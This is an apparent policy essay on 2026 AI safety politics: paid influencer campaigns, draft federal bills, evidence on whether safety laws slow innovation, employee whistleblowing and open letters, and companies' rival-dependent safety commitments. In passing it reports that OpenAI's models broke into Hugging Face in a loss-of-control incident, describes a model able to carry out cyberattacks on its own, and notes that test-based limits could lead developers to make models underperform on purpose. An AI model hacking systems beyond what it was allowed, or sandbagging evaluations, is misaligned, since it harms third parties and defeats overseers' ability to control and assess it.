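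Counting the liability argument as a line of attack also groups it with posts that use insults such as "doomer cult." The claim that courts can deal with AI harm is a policy position, and someone who works for a venture capital firm may hold it sincerely.

### Innovation Council Action and the paid posts

Among the groups Johnston named, Innovation Council Action was unusually close to Sacks. It launched in March 2026 with his endorsement. In November, Hashim found a Utah filing that listed the group's three directors. Two were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded, and the third appeared to be a fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had repeated Sacks's warnings about capture and often posted videos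 of him and Huang.

The online criticism grew while election funding for the same cause shrank. Innovation Council Action had pledged to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but Hashim reported that the money never materialized and that the group dissolved its political action committee before the committee had raised or spent anything. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

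Payment would be better evidence of coordination than a burst of similar posts. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on November 16, Philip Dowdell looked for evidence of payment by tracing the links in influencers' posts. The links usually went through an intermediate web address before reaching the article. That address contained a code identifying the influencer and the campaign, which would let somebody count the clicks and pay for them. Several technical clues connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers by results.

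Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote them over more than a year. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, while three took a cautious or pro-safety position. Most posts did not disclose payment. One post that did disclose it named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment.

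The link trail makes it very likely that someone was paying, though it rarely shows who. Model Republic tied some campaigns to Innovation Council Action partly because they promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel, but another client could have paid to spread those articles. The campaigns also began long before Coxon resigned. They show that undisclosed payment was common in this debate, but not whether anyone paid for the attacks on him.

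### The White House changes course

The administration began to act on some of the fears about AI even as officials mocked them. The White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. It also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Hashim and Irwin reported that a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The new body also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic a security threat, to set up a way to report incidents.

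None of these steps forced a developer to slow down, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger was a hoax. In a July letter, Amodei and more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked the government to prepare for similar steps.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the states

Congress also had proposals to consider. A Senate draft appeared in September, and a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Anthropic's draft included thresholds of harm and a clause preempting state laws, and soon drew objections.

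The two provisions, the harm threshold and preemption, matter more in combination. The threshold determines which dangers a developer has to plan for. An attack that killed 30 people with a model's help, for example, could fall below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a federal law sets a high threshold but lets states go further, a state can cover these smaller disasters. If the law also preempts the states, there may be no AI safety rule that covers them.

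Asking for preemption was awkward for Anthropic, which had lobbied in 2025 against the ten-year ban on state laws and had supported SB 53. It was at most a partial reversal, because the company had already spoken in favor of a federal standard, which the 2025 ban did not offer. The merit of replacing state duties with federal ones depends on whether the federal duties are at least as strong. A company that writes the bill has an obvious interest in how that question is judged, and Anthropic deserves the same suspicion that OpenAI met when it asked California to accept federal agreements in place of SB 53's requirements.

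However, Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over a bill in Massachusetts. The three companies should have been able to agree on the bill if they had been using safety law together to shut out smaller rivals.

### Five principles and a speed limit

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles that Amodei thought a law should contain. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and govern the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei said Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps toward following the framework voluntarily. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build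 it first.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois already contain versions of the first two principles. A law requiring embedded evaluators would answer much of Karpf's complaint if it included penalties for violations. The speed limit is new, because none of the state laws restricts how fast a developer may improve its models.

It would also be difficult to write. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to check, but it would miss recursive self-improvement, in which a developer's AI agents find ways to train better models with the same chips. A limit on test scores would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Officials could instead restrict how much research AI agents may do without a person's approval, but an evaluator inside the company would have to check whether people read the work before approving it. The fourth principle therefore depends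 heavily on the third.

Safety advocates were not entirely satisfied either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the speed limit because the right speed depends on how hard the safety problems are. If they need a year or two of extra work, as Amodei hoped in September, a modest slowdown may be enough, but if they are much harder, developers could obey the limit and still build dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them.

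## Whether safety laws slow innovation

Amodei's speed limit would slow AI development on purpose. Opponents of much weaker laws had argued for years that those laws would slow it as a side effect. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made this argument in general terms for Andreessen Horowitz in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published in September 2025 while California's legislature was still debating SB 53. They wrote that many state AI laws impose costs outside the state "that far outweigh local benefits".

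Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A safety law costs companies money and time.
2. These costs fall on the people who innovate.
3. Companies therefore build less, or build it somewhere else.
4. The loss is greater than the harm the law prevents.

Nobody seriously disputes that complying with legal duties costs companies something. Whether those costs slow innovation, and whether any slowdown outweighs the law's benefits, depends on which companies the law covers, what they would have done without it and how much harm it prevents, so evidence about one kind of law may not apply well to another.

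### Investment after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence for the argument comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) examined venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They subtracted the change in American deals after the law took effect from the change in European deals over the same period, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both places equally, such as a worldwide boom in start-ups.

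European ventures closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than a comparison with American ventures would predict, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary of the study by its publisher, INFORMS. The gap was about 31 percent for companies that depended heavily on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old.

The method can overstate the loss to the world as a whole. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of Berlin, Europe loses a deal and the United States gains one, so the gap between them grows by two deals. That effect was probably modest, because a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the data end less than a year after the law took effect, so they can't show whether investment later recovered. The drop was larger in the first six months, when companies were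 still unsure what regulators would accept.

The follow-up study *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by European investors fell by 13 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. A revised version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) again found that Americans less often led European deals or invested alone. American investors evidently became more cautious about Europe, but the study did not find that founders moved abroad, which Jia and colleagues raise only as a long-run possibility.

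### The missing apps

The GDPR may also have reduced the number of new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent. The losses seem to have included future successes, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. This is a serious point in the accelerationists' favor, because it means regulators can't assume a new cost will weed out only bad products. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that consumers would eventually get 32 percent less benefit from apps than without the GDPR.

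Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and the store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store shrank only slightly that year, even though the law also applied to its apps.

The Apple comparison is strong evidence against the one-third figure, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Apple charged developers $99 a year while Google charged $25 once, so Google's store probably held more neglected apps that a small new cost could push out. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, whose answers had little to do with Google's purge. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged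 some apps, though fewer than the one-third figure implies.

These studies are more relevant to some AI laws than to others. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including solo app developers, and it restricted the targeted advertising that many apps relied on for revenue. A law on AI hiring tools is similar in that it applies to thousands of ordinary firms. SB 53 covers a small number of developers and doesn't restrict how they earn money, so its effects are hard to predict from those of the GDPR.

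### Fixed costs and small firms

Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they burden small firms most. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) opposes state AI laws on these grounds. It puts the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business, and cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. A 2021 study for the European Commission gave the same percentage, but for makers of high-risk systems who had none of the required safeguards.

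The article's example is a hiring tool that must satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City. That is a fair complaint about hiring rules, but state laws on frontier models are more consistent with each other. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center found that the laws in California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core duties, and together form "a coherent compliance regime".

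Legislators have mostly dealt with fixed costs by exempting small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's is aimed at small developers.

An exemption for small companies can itself slow innovation if companies stay small to keep it. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French labor rules that begin at 50 employees. It found that firms just below the limit were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules lowered innovation across the economy by more than 5 percent. But a French firm could avoid the rules by not hiring one more worker, while an AI developer would have to keep its annual revenue from growing past $500 million, which makes sense only if the law would cost it a great deal.

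### A company with $500 million in revenue

The available estimates suggest that a frontier transparency law costs much less than that. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a market-oriented think tank, asked AI models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their answers, reported in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The version he described still required outside audits, so SB 53 should take less work.

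Guesses by AI models are weak evidence, but they can be compared with a rough official figure. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that trade groups called this a significant underestimate. He also gives hourly rates from other sources, including $100.61 for lawyers and $395 for contract engineers.

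The table applies these figures to a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which most of SB 53's duties apply. The last row is deliberately pessimistic.

| Assumption | Hours | Hourly cost | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, highest estimate, lawyers' wages | 2,810 | $100.61 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| Later year, highest estimate, lawyers' wages | 1,600 | $100.61 | $161,000 | 0.03% |
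| First year, highest estimate, contract engineers | 2,810 | $395 | $1.1 million | 0.22% |
| Ten times the highest first-year estimate, very expensive staff | 28,100 | $500 | $14 million | 2.8% |

In the pessimistic case, compliance would take the equivalent of about 14 people working full time. A company would notice that expense, but it would spend at least ten times as much on computing to train one model large enough for the law to cover.

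Engine, the start-up lobby, estimates a young start-up's budget at about $50,000 a month, so spending $283,000 on the same work would take almost half of its annual budget. SB 53 doesn't put its full duties on such companies. If it did, the fixed-cost argument would be sound.

### Paperwork and precautions

The extra cost is smaller still because large developers were already doing much of this work. They usually publish a system card or model card, a document describing a new model and how they tested it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that developers that already disclose the required details this way meet that part of SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that the state bills that became law were modest ones "that mirror industrial practice". Even Rinehart's own institute, AEI, has published a favorable view of such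 laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Precautions can cost far more than paperwork. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened security around training and testing, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The table leaves out such costs because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own precautions.

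A law requiring these precautions could slow a developer down. OpenAI's statement is good evidence for the accelerationists on this point because the company is describing its own research. But OpenAI evidently thought the delay was worth it, since no law required it to take those precautions.

### When rules attract customers

A rule can also increase sales if customers have been avoiding a product because they can't judge its quality. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants with an A grade then took in more money. They also found that fewer people fell ill, but other researchers later disputed this. On privacy law, Janßen and colleagues cite studies in which a company lost some customers after the GDPR but the remaining ones became more valuable, offsetting the loss.

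Neither case closely resembles frontier AI. A diner can read a letter grade in a restaurant window, but few businesses will read a long safety framework before buying access to a model. If disclosure makes people more willing to use AI, it will probably do so through insurers, auditors and large buyers, who read such documents as part of their work. No study yet appears to have measured whether SB 53 has had this effect.

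### Weighing the cost against the harm

A law that slows innovation may still be worthwhile if it prevents a greater harm. The GDPR studies measure lost deals and apps but not the value of the privacy people gained, so they don't settle whether the law was worthwhile.

The disagreement over SB 53 is about whether the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to justify its cost. As a rough calculation, suppose the law fully covers ten developers and each spends $1.1 million a year on it, or $11 million in total. If a catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, SB 53's financial threshold, the law would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 1.1 percentage points. Somebody who thinks these disasters are very unlikely can reasonably doubt that published safety plans would do that. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points would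 be enough.

Safety laws could cost developers much more if they delayed releases. If a new model earned $10 billion a year more than the one it replaced, each week of delay would cost its developer about $190 million, and customers would lose something too. Opponents therefore have a much better economic argument against laws that make developers wait than against laws that make them write reports. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its report when it releases a model and doesn't need permission to release it.

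### California since January 2026

In the eleven months since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, events have not matched the gloomier predictions about state laws. No frontier developer appears to have left California because of the law. Investors kept paying more for AI companies, and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between two funding rounds in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes "striking advances" in AI during the year after the law passed.

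Some models reached customers late or were temporarily withdrawn, mainly for reasons other than safety laws. In April, Anthropic restricted access to an early version of Mythos because the model was so good at finding software flaws. In June, it took Fable and Mythos offline because of the federal export order. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model, which it thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. SB 53 may have influenced the April and August decisions, because it holds large developers to their published safety frameworks, but both companies had adopted such frameworks before the law existed.

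Enforcement has been light. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". No penalty appears to have followed, but that doesn't show that developers are obeying the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

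Complying with SB 53 also costs little partly because the law requires little. Developers generally have to report a loss of control only if it leads to injury or damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, which Scott Wiener called a mistake. Compliance costs could rise depending on how detailed California decides safety frameworks must be, which Ziosi and colleagues treat as an open question.

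OpenAI lobbied to weaken California's SB 53 in 2025 but now wants to build on it. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law that would adopt the requirements of California, New York and Illinois and preempt state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In August OpenAI asked California to also require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing.

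OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for more requirements like those in SB 53 if it found the law crippling, but it could also gain if smaller rivals had to pay for the same monitoring. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. The warning is more believable because Kimura's company might well win business from a monitoring requirement. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between that view and the warning.

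### Why SB 53 is a poor test of SB 1047

SB 53's record is evidence against the idea that any state law on frontier models would drive companies away, but it doesn't show what would have happened under SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. SB 1047 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer unsure how a court would judge a risk might have delayed a model or kept its weights private. SB 53 mainly requires the developer to disclose what it did about the risk.

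Research on medical implants supports the fear that liability for AI developers would hurt their customers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found that American patents for new implants fell by about a third, relative to patents for other medical devices, after lawsuits frightened the companies that supplied plastics for implants. Start-ups depend on large developers' models much as implant makers depended on those suppliers. But SB 1047 concerned only catastrophes, whereas the suppliers faced claims from thousands of ordinary patients.

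SB 1047 also required outside audits from 2026. Legislators considering audits for SB 53 planned to delay them so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A shortage of auditors could have made SB 1047's earlier deadline expensive to meet.

The laws that passed are also an unrepresentative sample of those proposed. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals failed while moderate ones became law, so most of the laws available to study are ones that large companies could easily accept.

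SB 53's effect is hard to measure because AI was growing so fast in 2026. A law that slowed development by 2 percent would delay a developer by about a week over a year, and nobody could detect that from release dates. Researchers also lack a comparison group like the one in the GDPR studies, since every leading American developer does business in California.

Europe offers partial evidence, since most leading developers have kept selling there under the AI Act's stricter duties. They have held some products back, but mostly because of other laws. However, the European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how they behave when they can be penalized. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which should show how much audits cost. No state has enacted a release ban like the one in SB 1047.

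## Whether the pressure silences people and weakens safety measures inside companies

Critics of the industry suspect that name-calling, lawsuits and political attacks have made worried employees keep quiet and made companies take fewer precautions. The silence would be a chilling effect, in which people hold back because they fear a penalty, even though nobody has forbidden them to speak or act. Nobody can count the objections that employees decided not to raise, although researchers can count the apps or investments that disappear after a law takes effect.

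### How silence could spread

An employee who considers criticizing an employer in public has to weigh what the criticism might achieve against what they might lose. Someone who owns $2 million in company shares and sees a 5 percent chance of losing them has an expected loss of $100,000, not counting legal fees. A lawsuit against one critic makes the others raise their estimates of the risk. A label such as "decel" or "doomer" is a milder threat, but it could make a future employer or investor turn the person down.

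People also consider what they think their colleagues believe. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence", in which people, fearing isolation, watch which opinions are gaining ground and say less if they think they are in the minority. Their silence makes their side look smaller than it is, so more of them fall silent. The economist Timur Kuran studied how people misstate what they want because of social pressure, which he called preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it can hide widespread discontent until a small event brings it into the open, as happened in Eastern Europe in 1989.

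Suppose ten researchers all privately want their company to delay a model. One will say so regardless of what the others do, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten speak. But if the first researcher reads about a subpoena and decides to wait for someone else to speak first, nobody speaks, although the other nine are as willing as before.

People do tend to keep quiet when they see little support for their opinion, but the effect is usually weak. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between how much support people saw for their opinion and how willing they were to express it. The effect could be larger inside a company, because an AI researcher with a valuable job and unsold shares generally has more to lose than the people in such studies.

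### What would count as evidence

Silence alone is weak evidence of pressure, because most people who don't sign an open letter either disagree with it or have other things to do. A better test would be to ask employees what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. If most of them wanted a precaution but assumed that most of their colleagues didn't, the conditions for a spiral of silence would exist. Researchers could then tell half the employees how many of their colleagues wanted it and see whether that half became more willing to speak.

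Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Among those who learned the true figure, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest.

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment at an AI company. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has been running an anonymous survey of staff at six developers about what stops them from raising concerns, and plans to publish a report. The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* mentions anonymous surveys in which employees reported fearing retaliation. Such fear is plausible, though people who have it may also be more likely to answer these surveys.

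Interviews from 2024 suggest another motive for silence. Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of leading developers, for a report commissioned by the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo (*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, 2024) that many who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they blew the whistle. They avoided speaking publicly partly so that they could keep arguing in private. Employees could therefore stay silent even when their employer listens to internal critics rather than punishing them.

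### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees either sign an agreement not to criticize the company or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars (The Markup, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking about $2 million in vested equity, 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's equity and had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then removed the terms that barred criticism.

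That July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements violated federal securities law, according to Longterm Wiki. They said, among other things, that the agreements made employees waive their legal rights as whistleblowers.

OpenAI's threat to take former employees' shares could work even if the company never took any, because few people would risk most of their savings to criticize a former employer. But these contracts are poor evidence that the "decel" label silences people, since their terms had nothing to do with accelerationists or any safety law.

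Later evidence about OpenAI is ambiguous. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no publicly reported case of whistleblowing or retaliation there since the summer. Employees could have had nothing to report, or they could have been afraid to speak up. During the same months OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits, and Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, criticized this despite the possible risk to his career. OpenAI dissolved his team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). He was still at OpenAI in July, when he signed an open letter about the pace of AI, so the dissolution may not have been punishment for his criticism.

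### Four letters from employees

Employees have often spoken out together. Weeks after the Vox report, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). In September 2024, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported an employee statement supporting SB 1047. Google and OpenAI employees wrote "We Will Not Be Divided" in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2026, staff of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

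| Letter | What the signers wanted | Signers | Names withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Freedom for staff to criticize companies over risks | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Statement on SB 1047, September 2024 | Safety tests and reasonable safeguards, as in the bill | 113 to about 120 | Some; share unclear |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms | Nearly 1,000 | Signers could choose; share unclear |
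| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 on the first day | 267 (23.5%) |

The Right to Warn signers asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement may bar criticism of the company over risks, and no company may punish such criticism by taking away vested pay.
2. Current and former staff get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
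3. Staff may raise concerns with the public as well, if they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The anonymous signatures on this letter are what a chilling effect would produce. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while six of the eight former employees gave theirs. Leaving a company evidently makes it easier to speak, but it also lets the company question a critic's motives. When former OpenAI staff opposed its restructuring in 2025, a company spokesperson said that some of them now worked at Anthropic. The group behind their letter replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked there, Fortune reported.

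The SB 1047 statement is better evidence that people will speak despite the risk. According to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They publicly contradicted their employers while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. Still, the 15 at OpenAI were a tiny share of its staff of well over a thousand at the time. Nobody knows how many of the others agreed with the signers, sided with the company or had not read the bill.

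### What 1,134 signatures show

*Pacing the Frontier* had far more signers, but signing it took less courage because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, their senior leaders signed, and it did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

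Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have signed before they knew their employer would endorse the letter. Others may have been worried about their next employer, their immigration status or online abuse. The list doesn't include their reasons, so we can't tell how many feared their current company.

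Some people went much further than the letter under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival required coordinating to slow it down. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, expected some "accelerationist followers" to dislike the letter and signed anyway. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, collects these comments, which are hard to reconcile with a strong fear of the "decel" label at OpenAI that summer.

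Signing rates differed widely between companies. Thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google's staff may have felt less free to sign the letter, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and its staff may have shared it more with each other.

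The growth from 13 signers to more than a thousand in two years resembles the sudden changes that Kuran described. But people may have changed their minds, since OpenAI had disclosed a week before the 2026 letter that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The 2026 letter also asked for less than the earlier one. Thezvi, who supports it, thinks its wording attracted people who would not have endorsed a slowdown. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. If some signers privately wanted a stronger statement, their caution would show up in the mild text rather than in missing signatures. The text may equally reflect what most of them believed.

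A long list of signatures can break a spiral of silence by showing each reader how many colleagues agree. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was partly meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took extreme risks seriously. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, used the same phrase to explain why he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter accused the Pentagon of using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter gathered nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

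### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause, in which Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Google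 DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

These clauses make some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to give the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled model adds another chance of an accident. The clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

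Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new version made any delay depend largely on whether Anthropic was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that promises to stop alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

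*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest linked to Anthropic's share sale, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signers include Soares and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who agree on little else. If they meant the February revision, "weakened" is fair because it made a firm promise to pause conditional, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced and explained the change.

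California's SB 53 doesn't prevent such revisions. A large developer must follow its published framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that relaxed a safeguard under a clause about rivals would arguably still be following its framework.

### Competition and politics as causes

Competition can weaken safety measures without any political pressure. Suppose a safeguard would delay two rival companies' next models by three months. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but a company that waits alone loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. Each company earns more by skipping the safeguard whatever the other does, even if both would rather they both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing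 the Frontier* also refers to "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, another researcher blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

The timing of the rival clauses supports this explanation. Anthropic adopted its 2024 clause before Donald Trump returned to office and a year before David Sacks accused it of fearmongering. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added theirs without facing a similar campaign.

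Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to interpret, because Anthropic published it the same day that Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. But two days later Anthropic refused, risking the loss of all its military business. A company weakening its policies to please the administration would have had more reason to accept the terms. The dispute was also about how the military could use Claude, while the revision mostly concerned when Anthropic would train and release new models.

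Political pressure can still work through competition. Hours after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for surveillance. The government could punish a refusal more easily because another supplier was available.

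Opposition to safety laws may have a similar effect. A law that required the same safeguard of every developer would remove the $2 billion penalty for waiting alone. A campaign that defeats the law leaves that penalty in place. Anthropic named an anti-regulatory political climate among the reasons for its February revision, along with the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. That is direct evidence of political influence, although a company explaining why it loosened a promise has an interest in blaming circumstances.

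Companies also added precautions while the political attacks continued. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its possible cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Fear of a serious accident evidently outweighed commercial pressure at OpenAI, at least for a while.

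### Fears about unreleased models

By November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

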